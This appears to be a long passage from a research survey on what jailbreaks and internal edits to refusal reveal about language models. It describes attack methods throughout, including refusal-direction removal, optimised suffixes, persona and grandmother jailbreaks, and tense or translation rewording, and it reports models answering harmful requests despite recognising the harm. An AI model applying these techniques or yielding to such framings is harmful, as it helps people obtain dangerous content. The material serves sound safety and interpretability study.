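The edit was also tried on 24 random heads, one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as editing every head, yet none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is typical, about 200 heads in the model would work equally well, although with only 24 tested, the number could plausibly be from 70 to 430.

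These edits are not entirely local to the chosen heads. The strength a · o depends on every head in the layer, so an edit at one head can use information from the other 31. It can also write any vector that the head's output matrix allows, regardless of what the head normally writes. The edit may therefore use the head only to write to the residual stream, which would explain why edits at so many heads succeed. A stricter test would restrict a to the chosen heads too.

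The probe-selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities of fixed answers, not on what the model writes. Wang and Veitch accept that these heads may matter for what the model "knows", but don't consider the advantage rigorous evidence of this. They conclude that a successful edit alone can't show that a behaviour is localised, whatever the behaviour. One clear counterexample is enough to support that conclusion, but it doesn't make all edits uninformative, because an edit with nothing to optimise has much less freedom to succeed at an arbitrary site.

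### Attacks are optimised too

Attacks on refusal often come from a similar search. Arditi and colleagues kept the direction whose removal did most to stop refusals, and Kazemi and colleagues chose the value at which to fix their neuron. Many jailbreak suffixes also come from an optimiser. Such a search keeps any attack that works, whether or not the part of the model it acts on normally contributes to refusal.

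In Yin and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3, suppressing the selected heads stopped nearly all refusals, while suppressing random heads as a control stopped very few. Both sets were edited the same way, using a vector traced back from the refusal direction, so the comparison resembles the standard edit on Alpaca. The selected heads are much more sensitive to this kind of edit, but the control doesn't show what would happen if each random set received the best edit for its own heads.

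The figure of five heads in 24 probably doesn't apply to refusal. The number could be higher, because a single direction controls most refusals in many chat models, and a head in an early or middle layer might stop them just by writing against that direction. But it could also be lower, because some heads contribute more to refusal than others. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that removing heads specific to refusals for lack of knowledge usually weakened the internal signal for those refusals more than removing random heads did. That experiment used a fixed edit and measured an internal signal, so an optimised edit elsewhere might still stop refusals.

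*HeadEdit* (2026) shows that editing some sites has little effect even when they carry relevant information. In Qwen3-4B, larger random subspaces of the final hidden state predicted behaviours such as over-refusal more accurately, but editing along them had almost no effect. An edit in the middle of a model can act through many later layers, but only the conversion into token scores comes after the final hidden state.

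### Where a model stores a fact and where an edit works

Hase and colleagues had found a similar problem with facts. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer gave the correct answer. They then restored the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of that answer's probability this recovered. Separately, they used a method called ROME to edit one MLP layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer.

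In this model, tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit. The correlation between the tracing effect at a layer and the success of edits there was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

That comparison is a little unfair as a test of tracing. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But the high scores also show that an edit can override a fact from almost anywhere in the model. With other editing methods and goals, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the edit had to produce the true answer from the noisy input,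 which is close to what tracing does.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do. Where a model carries information and where one can best override it are different questions, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. A successful attack on a component may likewise show only that refusal can be overridden there. Hase and colleagues tested short factual prompts on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

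### Waking an unused pathway

An edit can also produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units and the output are

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit changes with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal from the input to the output.

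Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run where it was 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the run with input 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit, which normally carries the signal. The first unit differed between the two runs, and the patch moved part of that difference into the second unit, which affects the output.

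They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone, so that the right next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that one MLP layer contributed little to this task. An optimiser nevertheless found a direction inside that layer that seemed to carry the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues then removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, and compared it with a direction found in the residual stream:

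| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP has little effect without its disconnected part, while the one in the residual stream works almost as well without it. This may also explain the results on facts, because patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit that ROME makes. ROME could therefore succeed by activating an unused pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

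### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. Several of them had developed the search method. They apply the same check to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along what remains gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject a genuine direction.

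This counterexample works only if the remaining vector keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line the vector spans, which amounts to scaling it to length one, and the output is then 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled the same way, so we can't tell from the toy network whether the check works.

Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the experiments. They regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a site which halves the model's preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone, since three such sites together would. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues also fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues expect many directions to pass such a test and recommend training on many examples and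 testing on others.

Makelov and colleagues also argue that a misleading direction probably exists in every MLP layer between two components that exchange information. Wu and colleagues agree that directions with a disconnected part are common, but regard them as a normal part of how networks represent information. For research on attacks, the important question is whether the model uses the pathway when nobody edits it. Patching the whole MLP layer has almost no effect, which suggests that GPT-2 doesn't use the pathway, although two contributions that cancel out would give the same result.

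### Harmless and harmful departures

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that edits often push a model into states it doesn't reach by itself. This happened with three common methods, including adding the difference between two average states, which is also how researchers construct and apply a refusal direction. Combining values from different natural states can have the same effect. For example, if the natural states fill a circle, combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point outside the circle.

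A departure from a model's natural states is harmless for most purposes if later computations ignore it, but harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning one that stays inactive on natural inputs. In one example, a small network assigns states to class A or class B, and adding the average difference between the classes moves two class B states into class A. For one state, the change works through a unit that natural class A states use, but for the other, it works entirely through a unit that is inactive for every natural class A state. An edit that adds the same vector can therefore work through the natural mechanism on one input and bypass it on another.

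An edit may also have hidden effects that appear only in some contexts. It can seem safe on the test prompts but prime a pathway that changes the answer on a different prompt, and no one can test every context.

To reduce departures from natural states, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the search for an edit. The penalty pulls the edited state towards the average of natural states that have the intended values. On a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, a small penalty brought edited states closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate. But the penalty acts on both harmless and harmful departures, and Grant and colleagues offer no general way to tell them apart.

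### Planting hidden pathways to test for them

Liu and Chen (2026) propose such a test in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, that stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and making a verb agree with its subject. An intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism if it produced the intended answer only while the planted pathway was switched on.

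Their test reruns each successful intervention but keeps every later MLP neuron within the range it shows in natural runs that give the same answer. The score is

(margin before the limit − margin after it) / typical natural margin

where the margin is the gap between the scores of the two possible answers, and negative values count as zero. A high score means that the answer depended on unusual activity later in the model.

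Accuracy here is the chance that a wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, accuracy was 0.82 to 1.00. This is close to an upper limit, because the test is designed to detect out-of-range neurons. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, accuracy fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A version of the test that also compares combinations of neurons reached 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases, but only 0.48 for pronouns in Qwen.

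Measuring how unusual the edited state itself was did not work as a substitute. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than guessing in every model at telling genuine successes from edits that worked through planted pathways, because the planted-pathway edits tended to stay closer to natural states.

The results for optimised edits are the most relevant to attacks. On the pronoun task, when a detectable pathway was in place during the search, 81–100% of the successful edits relied mainly on that pathway. On verb agreement, where the natural signal was stronger, the share ranged from almost none in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen. An optimiser finds whichever route is easiest, whether or not it is the model's own mechanism.

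It is less clear how often this happens without planted pathways. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen found no successful full patch that relied heavily on out-of-range activity, and for ordinary optimised edits the share was at most 0.8%. When they barred the search from using either the direction it would normally find or the main direction of variation, the search still succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B.

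None of those edits depended heavily on out-of-range activity, so the search had probably found more of the natural signal, as Wu and colleagues would expect. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement did depend on it under the same restriction. Liu and Chen call these candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. The low figures elsewhere may leave out wrong-mechanism successes in which neurons stayed within their normal range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80–94% of those in which neurons left that range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and neither task involves refusal.

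### Damage to neighbouring requests

An edit can also mislead by being too broad. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) studied edits meant to repair jailbreaks by pushing a model towards refusal. They collected 400 harmful replies from eight open models and checked each one by hand. For each harmful prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants and ten harmless neighbours, five that kept the original prompt's structure and five that reused its most alarming words.

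They tested four steering methods on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours not refused | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
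| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |

CAST, which applies a refusal direction only when a prompt produces certain activations, barely changed the knowledge score. But the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose by 26 points. In Gemma-3-4B, that rate rose by 22 points while the knowledge score fell by half a point. The kind of harmless prompt refused also varied. With AlphaSteer, Llama mostly refused harmless prompts with the same structure as a harmful one, and seldom refused them because of alarming words.

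Researchers often use general ability tests to argue that an edit affects only refusal. These results show that such tests can miss most of an edit's side effects. An edit that restores refusals may depend on the form of a request, so its success doesn't show that the edited site represents harm.

### Edits that give better evidence

These problems are worst when researchers optimise an edit and judge it only by whether it works. Chowdhury and colleagues' exchanges have an advantage over suppression at a chosen strength because copying a component's value from another run leaves nothing to optimise. Liu and Chen's clean result for full patches supports this approach, but those patches replaced the whole residual stream at one position. Exchanging only three heads can still create a combination of values that never occurs naturally.

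If an edit has to be optimised, the researchers can test it on requests and attacks that weren't used in the optimisation. This guards against edits that fit only a few examples, the fault that Wu and colleagues found in the experiment on facts, but not against edits that work on every request through the wrong mechanism. When Liu and Chen tested their edits on new prompts, the planted pathways still worked.

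Controls need to match the kind of edit. When the edit removes heads, random heads are a fair comparison because every head gets the same treatment. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) compared its selected heads with 400 random samples across four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and none of the samples had as large an effect. *State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing* (2026) also drew its random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. Removing the 12 selected heads lowered accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, while none of the 60 random sets lowered it by more than 1.5. When the edit is optimised, each control site needs its own search with the same data and effort, as in the experiment on Alpaca.

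Researchers can also penalise unusual activity during the search. Liu and Chen tested this in GPT-2 with a penalty on later MLP activity. On the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on detectable planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they kept the search away from the natural signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the planted pathways. The penalty therefore helps only if the search can reach the real mechanism.

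A real jailbreak may itself push a model into unusual states, so keeping states within their normal range is not always the right aim. A researcher explaining how that jailbreak works should use the states it produces. A hidden pathway can also be the correct explanation of why an internal edit stops refusals, but citing that edit as evidence of how the unedited model refuses is misleading.

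## The argument over what a successful attack says about dispositions

People who cite jailbreaks as evidence about a model usually care more about how it tends to behave, and whether its refusals reflect anything stable, than about which head or layer changed. Philosophers call a standing tendency to behave in some way a disposition. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, so a thing can have a disposition it has never shown. This makes it hard to say when a test reveals a disposition, and philosophers have studied the problem using cases that resemble attacks on language models.

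### When a test misleads

The simplest theory of dispositions, the "simple conditional analysis", is that x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s. If this were right, striking a glass would be enough to show whether it is fragile. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls the analysis false and credits the philosopher C. B. Martin with refuting it.

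Martin imagined an "electro-fink", a device connected to a dead wire that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Testing the wire by touching it produces a current, although the wire wasn't disposed to conduct one until the test began. The device can also work in reverse and cut off a live wire at the first touch. The wire was disposed to conduct before the test, but the test produces no current. Lewis points out that a fast circuit-breaker does much the same.

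Johnston, in *How To Speak of The Colors* (1992), describes two other ways a test can mislead. A fragile cup may have packing inside that stops it from deforming when struck. The cup is still fragile, but the packing masks its fragility. A gold chalice is not fragile, but it would break when dropped if an angel had decided to shatter it. Because the angel would cause the break, the chalice only mimics fragility. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, calls masks "antidotes", because some antidotes let a person survive a poison without changing the poison.

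Some philosophers defend the simple analysis by describing the stimulus more exactly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), they hold that the packed cup is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not when struck with it. Others, including David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, replace the single test with a range of possible cases, each specified in every relevant detail. They hold that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of those cases. A packed cup is still fragile because it would break in most cases where something strikes it. The weakness of this account is that there are infinitely many cases and no agreed way to weigh them.

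### Attacks as tests

None of these philosophers was writing about language models, so applying their cases to attacks takes some interpretation. For attacks that do more than reword the request, these seem to be the closest parallels:

| What the attacker does | Closest case | What a harmful answer shows about the original model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats a plain request until one sampled reply answers it | Striking a glass many times | It already had a weak tendency to answer |
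| Leaves out the developer's system prompt | Taking the packing out of a cup | The weights had a tendency that the system prompt masked |
| Fine-tunes the model on harmful examples | Making a dead wire live | How easily training can create the tendency |
| Pushes chosen components hard against refusal | Shattering a gold chalice | That the edit can force an answer |

Jailbreak prompts are harder to classify. The attacker's text is part of the stimulus, and the model processes it with the same weights as any other text, so neither the wire nor the chalice is a good comparison. If a prompt works reliably, nobody disputes that the model is disposed to answer that request when it appears in that prompt. The dispute is about broader terms such as "safe" and "aligned", which don't specify which conditions count, just as "fragile" doesn't.

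On the proportional account, one successful prompt is weak evidence of a broad disposition, because the attacker searched for it. A search that tries thousands of suffixes and reports the one that worked doesn't show how common such suffixes are. The attack success rate doesn't show this either, since it measures the share of requests on which one attack works, not the share of possible prompts that would work.

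### Whether safety training is a mask

Handfield and Bird (2007) give a reason to doubt the common description of safety training as a mask over a base model that would answer anything, and of jailbreaks as removing it. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, they argue that a thing with a built-in mask doesn't have the masked disposition. In their example, Joon is lactose intolerant but can drink milk after mixing in the enzyme that digests lactose. Jim's body makes the same enzyme, and nobody would say that he is also lactose intolerant and that his enzyme masks it.

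Safety training changes the weights, so a chat model resembles Jim, whose body makes the enzyme. By this reasoning, the model is not disposed to answer plain harmful requests, even if its base model would have answered them. Removing the refusal direction is like stopping Jim's body from making the enzyme. His discomfort afterwards would show what the enzyme did, but not that he had been intolerant all along. A system prompt is more like the enzyme in Joon's drink, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

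Other philosophers, including Michael Fara, hold that a thing can have both a disposition and a built-in mask. Bird's own earlier paper has an example that seems to support them. An irascible man believes that anger is a sin, so he keeps quiet when someone provokes him. Bird still describes him as irascible, although his self-control is as much a part of him as his temper.

The difference may be that the man's anger is active while he suppresses it, whereas nothing in Jim is reacting badly to milk. A chat model would then resemble the irascible man if a tendency to answer is active while it refuses, and Jim otherwise. The evidence is thin and mixed. The agreement head in Llama 2 was almost inactive on plain harmful requests. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a tendency to finish the sentence did compete with refusal, but that was under a jailbreak.

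Handfield and Bird also stress that we must say which object has the disposition. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, but the system made up of that pile, moderating rods and a working fail-safe mechanism is not. Likewise, when a company's product combines a model with a system prompt and filters, the model may have a disposition that the product lacks.

### Conflicts between norms

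Developers commonly train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that the most effective and persistent jailbreaks set these norms against one another. In one example, a student who needs to practise for a school debate asks for a one-sided speech on a morally sensitive question. The model can't fully help the student and also avoid producing hateful material.

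A person in this position can weigh the two norms. Millière uses the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a consideration that counts in favour of an act and what one should do all things considered. For example, a promise is a reason to turn up on time, but preventing a serious accident on the way matters more. Millière claims that ordinary chat models have no process for weighing norms in this way. Training has given them one disposition to help and another to avoid harm, and the reply depends on which one the prompt's wording activates more strongly.

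Millière calls this alignment shallow for two reasons. Training leaves the harmful capacities in place and only makes them harder to elicit, so a little fine-tuning can bring them back. It also teaches responses to particular kinds of prompt, and those responses don't carry over reliably to new kinds.

Millière responds to the objection that the models are simply gullible by arguing that the debate request is plausible, and that the conflict would remain even if the student were telling the truth. A well-known jailbreak seems to support the objection, because it asks the model to play a dead grandmother who used to recite instructions for making a weapon at bedtime, and few people would fall for that. But models can say that the story is odd when someone asks them about it, so they don't lack the relevant knowledge.

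Writing out their thinking before they reply doesn't always stop reasoning models from producing harmful content. Millière tested DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model in early 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken. Its reasoning sometimes included a safety concern, but the model then gave the harmful answer anyway. In another case, the model refused in its final reply but had already set out the harmful content in its reasoning. These examples suggest that the written reasoning had little control over the outcome, but they are individual demonstrations and don't show how often this happens. Showing that the conflict itself is responsible would also require comparing such prompts with others of similar length and style that offer no reason to help.

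It is less certain that these failures show a missing capacity. Millière accepts that people fall for similar tricks, for example when a fraudster poses as a colleague with an urgent deadline, but attributes these failures to time pressure, stress and mental load. In Johnston's terms, such pressures mask a capacity that people still have. Millière argues that AI systems don't face the same constraints, so their failures can't be explained in the same way.

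But models may be subject to interference of their own. Kabir and Tiganj's reinforcement-trained Qwen model answered nearly every harmful request, yet stopped giving harmful answers when they told it to reflect before answering. Even if that instruction was partly a hint to refuse, the model had kept an unused ability to refuse.

Millière sees promise in "deliberative alignment", an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about safety policies before replying. The company's o1 model, trained this way, blocked more harmful content and refused fewer legitimate requests. But on the StrongREJECT benchmark, the most effective jailbreaks still succeeded 28% of the time. Millière takes the improvement as support for the diagnosis, but it could also have come from safety training that covered more kinds of prompt.

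### Models that seem to know the rule

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, draws the stronger conclusion that successful jailbreaks are evidence of inner misalignment. Inner misalignment means that a model trained to behave well is internally pursuing some other objective, which may only show when conditions change. The author, apparently Jeremy Andreoletti, is responding to the view that capable models will pick up human values more or less by default because the text they learn from is full of them.

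The argument is limited to unmistakably harmful requests, such as for help with hacking a hospital. No human rater rewarded a model for explaining how to make nerve gas, so the training signal favoured the right behaviour. The companies also had strong commercial reasons to stop jailbreaks. The rule against helping people cause obvious serious harm is simple, common in the training text and heavily reinforced afterwards, so if models learned any value by default, it should have been this one. But for years attackers have got round the rule by translating a request, encoding it or putting it in the past tense.

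Andreoletti rejects the reply that a successful attack shows only a lack of robustness, because the models seem to know the rule and break it anyway. The evidence that they know it is mixed, since harmfulness signals stay high under some jailbreaks but seem to drop under others. A model can also recognise the danger too late, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it spelled out the hidden name of a weapon. The premise therefore has to be checked for each kind of attack.

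Even where the premise holds, a model that breaks a rule need not have a rival objective. A model that had learned a loose collection of refusal habits, with no objective behind them, would fail in much the same way. Andreoletti's own description of the models as having learned "narrow proxies" for the rule fits such a model just as well. Kwon's comparison with base models also suggests that prefilled answers succeed mainly through ordinary text continuation, which requires no hidden goal. Jailbreaks are therefore weaker evidence for inner misalignment than against alignment by default, which predicts that the rule should generalise.

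In the comments on the post, one reader objects that jailbreaks show only that alignment is imperfect, and that we should ask in which contexts it fails and how badly. Another points out that the right input, the correct password, also unlocks a cryptographic system, and that the important question is how hard that input is to find. By this measure, optimised suffixes are weaker evidence than the post's own examples, because anyone can translate a request or change its tense.

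Some commenters also argued about whether jailbreaks are inevitable. One cited a paper by Yotam Wolf and colleagues as proof that a suitable prompt can make any possible output almost certain, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. Wolf and colleagues claim in the abstract only that the probability rises with the length of the prompt. If the withdrawn claim were true, every model would be disposed to produce every possible output under some prompt, and we would learn nothing about a particular model from a successful attack.

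### Whether another persona gave the answer

The same commenter argues that the post assumes a single agent where there are many. On this view, a language model simulates characters, and alignment is a property of a character because it depends on having preferences. A well-known early jailbreak told the model to become "DAN", a character who can do anything. The helpful assistant may still be perfectly aligned, but DAN is replying instead. Whether the model itself is aligned would then have no single answer, because some of its characters may be aligned and others not.

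Andreoletti accepts that alignment applies more naturally to personas than to a whole model, but replies that safety depends on the whole model. Andreoletti argues that if alignment came by default, it should be easy to train a good persona and to make it dominant, even against realistic attacks. Andreoletti takes jailbreaks as strong evidence that making a good persona dominant is not easy, and the commenter agrees. Andreoletti also takes them as weak evidence that training a good persona is not easy, since some jailbreaks work without any change of persona.

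Their remaining disagreement is partly about whether to judge the assistant persona or the whole model. The persona may refuse reliably whenever it is active, while the model as a whole doesn't, because a prompt can replace the persona. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how the whole model behaves. The distinction matters more to someone trying to repair it, because strengthening the persona's values won't help if the attack replaces the persona. Whether attacks do this is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure personas directly.

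The persona reply also covers only some attacks. It fits those that assign the model a character, and the commenter extends it to attacks that give many examples of compliance or escalate over a long conversation. But requests in the past tense and strings of gibberish don't name a character. One could still say that a new persona must have appeared because the model complied, but that explanation is circular.

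### Whether the model acted reasonably on a false story

Another reply is that some jailbreaks deceive the model. Someone tricked into doing harm may have good values, like the boy in *Ender's Game* who destroys a planet because he thinks he is playing a simulation. The commenter who made the persona argument applies this to the grandmother story. If the user really had heard the recipe every night as a child, repeating it would do no further harm and might comfort someone in grief. In the commenter's view, the assistant was "conned" but made a reasonable moral decision. The commenter also counts this as evidence that models have learned a moral system, since otherwise there would be no point in giving them moral reasons.

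The post's answer is that the model knows the request is bad even while jailbroken. Another commenter uses this premise against the *Ender's Game* comparison, arguing that we would call a person unethical if they let someone talk them into murder while fully aware that it was wrong.

These positions predict different effects of the story inside the model. If the story deceives the model, the model should stop representing the request as harmful. Kumar and Ahuja found something like this for a "Developer Mode" prompt, which seemed to make a harmful request look like ordinary programming. But in Qwen2, the harmfulness signal usually persisted under the persuasion prompts that jailbroke the model, which are similar to the prompts the deception reply is about. A defender of that reply could answer that a request can look dangerous and still seem justified, as a surgeon's request for a scalpel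 might.

The grandmother story might justify an answer if it were true, but the debate story would not, as Millière points out, because hateful material remains harmful when the student is sincere. An experimenter could write pairs of stories matched in length, tone and emotional appeal, with only one story in each pair that would justify an answer if it were true. If a model answered both equally often, its moral reasoning would contribute little to the attack's success.

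The commenter who defends the deception reply has already observed that rewording a carefully tuned jailbreak usually makes it much less effective. The reworded version gives the same reasons, so those reasons can't fully explain why the original worked. This counts against the idea that the model is a reasonable but misinformed agent. It is also what Millière would predict, since on that account the exact wording determines which disposition prevails.

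### Meaningless suffixes and the dispute over images

An optimised suffix gives no moral reason, describes no character and makes no false claim, so the deception reply doesn't apply to it and the persona reply barely does. Millière excludes such attacks from the argument about norms and adds that a separate classifier can easily detect them. Easy detection may make them less of a practical problem, but it doesn't explain why they work.

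Researchers in computer vision had a similar dispute about changes to images that are too small for people to notice but can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), altered images so that a classifier assigned them to the wrong class. They then labelled the images with that wrong class and trained a new classifier on them. The new classifier did far better than chance on unaltered images. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that really help to predict the class, even though people can't see them.

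In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether predicting well is enough to make such a pattern a real feature of the world, or whether it might be an artefact of how networks process images. An artefact can be regular, and even informative to someone who understands how it arises, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a property of the object in the picture.

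Both possibilities have counterparts in research on suffixes. The suffixes that converged on the same few neurons in small safety classifiers resemble the result on images, because they exploited patterns the classifiers had learned. Attention sinks look more like an artefact, since they draw attention regardless of their meaning.

If a suffix works by making a harmful request look harmless, it reveals a fault in how the model reads text and is little or no evidence about the model's values. But if the model still registers the harm and answers anyway, Andreoletti's argument applies more strongly to the suffix than to a story, because gibberish gives the model no excuse for answering. Recordings of suffix attacks are inconclusive. The probes used by He and colleagues support the first explanation, while the concepts in *From Stories to Features* support the second.

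### Edits to the weights

An attack that changes a model's weights also changes the object being tested. This matters under the account of dispositions that Lewis proposed to replace the simple analysis. On his account, a thing is disposed to give a response if it has an internal property that would, together with the stimulus, cause the response, provided the thing kept that property long enough. A glass is still fragile even if a sorcerer would toughen it at the first blow, because it would break if it kept its present structure. By the same reasoning, a test of a model's disposition to refuse has to leave in place whatever produces the refusals. Fine-tuning on harmful examples and removing the refusal direction both alter it.

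Lewis also describes a glass that, when struck, would lose the structure that makes it fragile and instantly gain a different one that also makes it fragile. It would break, but not because of the fragility it had before the blow. Similarly, if an edit works through a pathway the model doesn't otherwise use, the edited model's answer wouldn't be a manifestation of any tendency to answer that the original model may have had.

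Edits to the weights therefore don't support claims about conflicting norms or deception, since the attacker may send the request in plain words. They also don't show that the original model knew a rule and broke it. They do support the first part of Millière's claim of shallowness, that safety training leaves harmful capacities in place. For example, Kabir and Tiganj's fine-tuned models can hardly have learned everything in their harmful replies from 64 examples. But a model can have a capacity without being disposed to use it.

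Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, sets a more demanding standard for showing that a model is aligned. It requires both approved outputs and evidence that the model's value-related dispositions stay stable under perturbation, unfamiliar inputs and changing incentives. This standard is sensible for prompts, but it needs a limit when the perturbation is an edit, because no disposition survives every change to the thing that has it. For example, a fragile glass stops being fragile when it is melted.

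The size of the edit still matters, because if removing a single direction stops most of a model's refusals, its disposition to refuse depends on very little. Coalson and Hong's retrained Llama model had a more robust disposition to refuse, at least against the edits used in its training.

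## Experiments on what lies behind the attacked behaviour

Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether a harmful answer comes from a tendency the model already had or from the attack itself. Besides the answer, they measured things such as which character the model's internal state resembles or what the model represents as true.

### An axis for the assistant persona

If a persona jailbreak works by replacing the assistant with another character, the model's internal state should move away from its usual place. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such a movement in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are larger than most models in this research. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five system prompts per role and the same 240 questions. A judge model discarded replies that didn't fit the role. The researchers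 then averaged the residual stream over the remaining replies to get one vector per role. The axis is

v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

This is the method used to find the refusal direction, applied to characters instead of requests. It would produce a direction even if the assistant had no special place among the roles. But the researchers also computed the direction along which the roles differ most from one another, without using the assistant. In the middle layer of every model, its cosine similarity with v was above 0.71, where 1 would mean the same direction.

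Part of the axis seems to have existed before safety training. Pushing two base models along the axis taken from their chat versions made them increasingly describe themselves as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants.

The persona jailbreaks assigned the models characters likely to help with a harmful request. They succeeded 65.3–88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the bare requests. Lu and colleagues followed one persona jailbreak through a long conversation in which Qwen played an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen's internal state moved far from the assistant's usual range, and the model answered every unethical request. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought the state back. Qwen then refused the next harmful request, for help with a fake passport, in half of the runs.

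Distance from the assistant is a weaker predictor of harmful answers across many roles. The researchers generated 2,750 opening turns in different roles and followed each with harmful questions. The position on the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39–0.52, so it accounts for roughly 15–27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gives more harmful answers as a demon.

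### Limiting the movement

To test whether the movement matters, Lu and colleagues set a floor τ on how far the state can fall along the axis:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

The edit, called activation capping, raises the state h to a floor τ if it is below it and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The floor is set near the assistant's typical value. Capping eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

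The result suggests that many of these jailbreaks need the movement to succeed. The effect may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on the same kinds of test. They also didn't take the restored value from a plain run of the same request, as activation patching would. The cap doesn't show that moving along the axis is sufficient for an attack. Pushing the state further from the assistant made the jailbreaks only slightly more successful, but they already worked most of the time. Moving the state by the same amount on plain harmful requests would be a better test of sufficiency.

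It is also unclear whether the cap restores a character. With capping, Qwen still agreed to play the information broker but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives, so the edit evidently restored harmless behaviour without removing the role. One explanation is that the axis overlaps with directions for refusal or harm, since the default assistant is also the character that refuses. Capping only along the part of v that is perpendicular to the refusal direction would separate the effect of the character from that of refusal.

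*Many Are My Names* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It builds a similar axis but uses it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction of the assistant persona. The study steered models with individual features that separate the assistant from storytelling. Most of these features were almost inactive while the model acted as the assistant, yet steering with them moved the model along the axis just as steering with the more active ones did. A direction can therefore control which character appears even if it is barely active in that setting.

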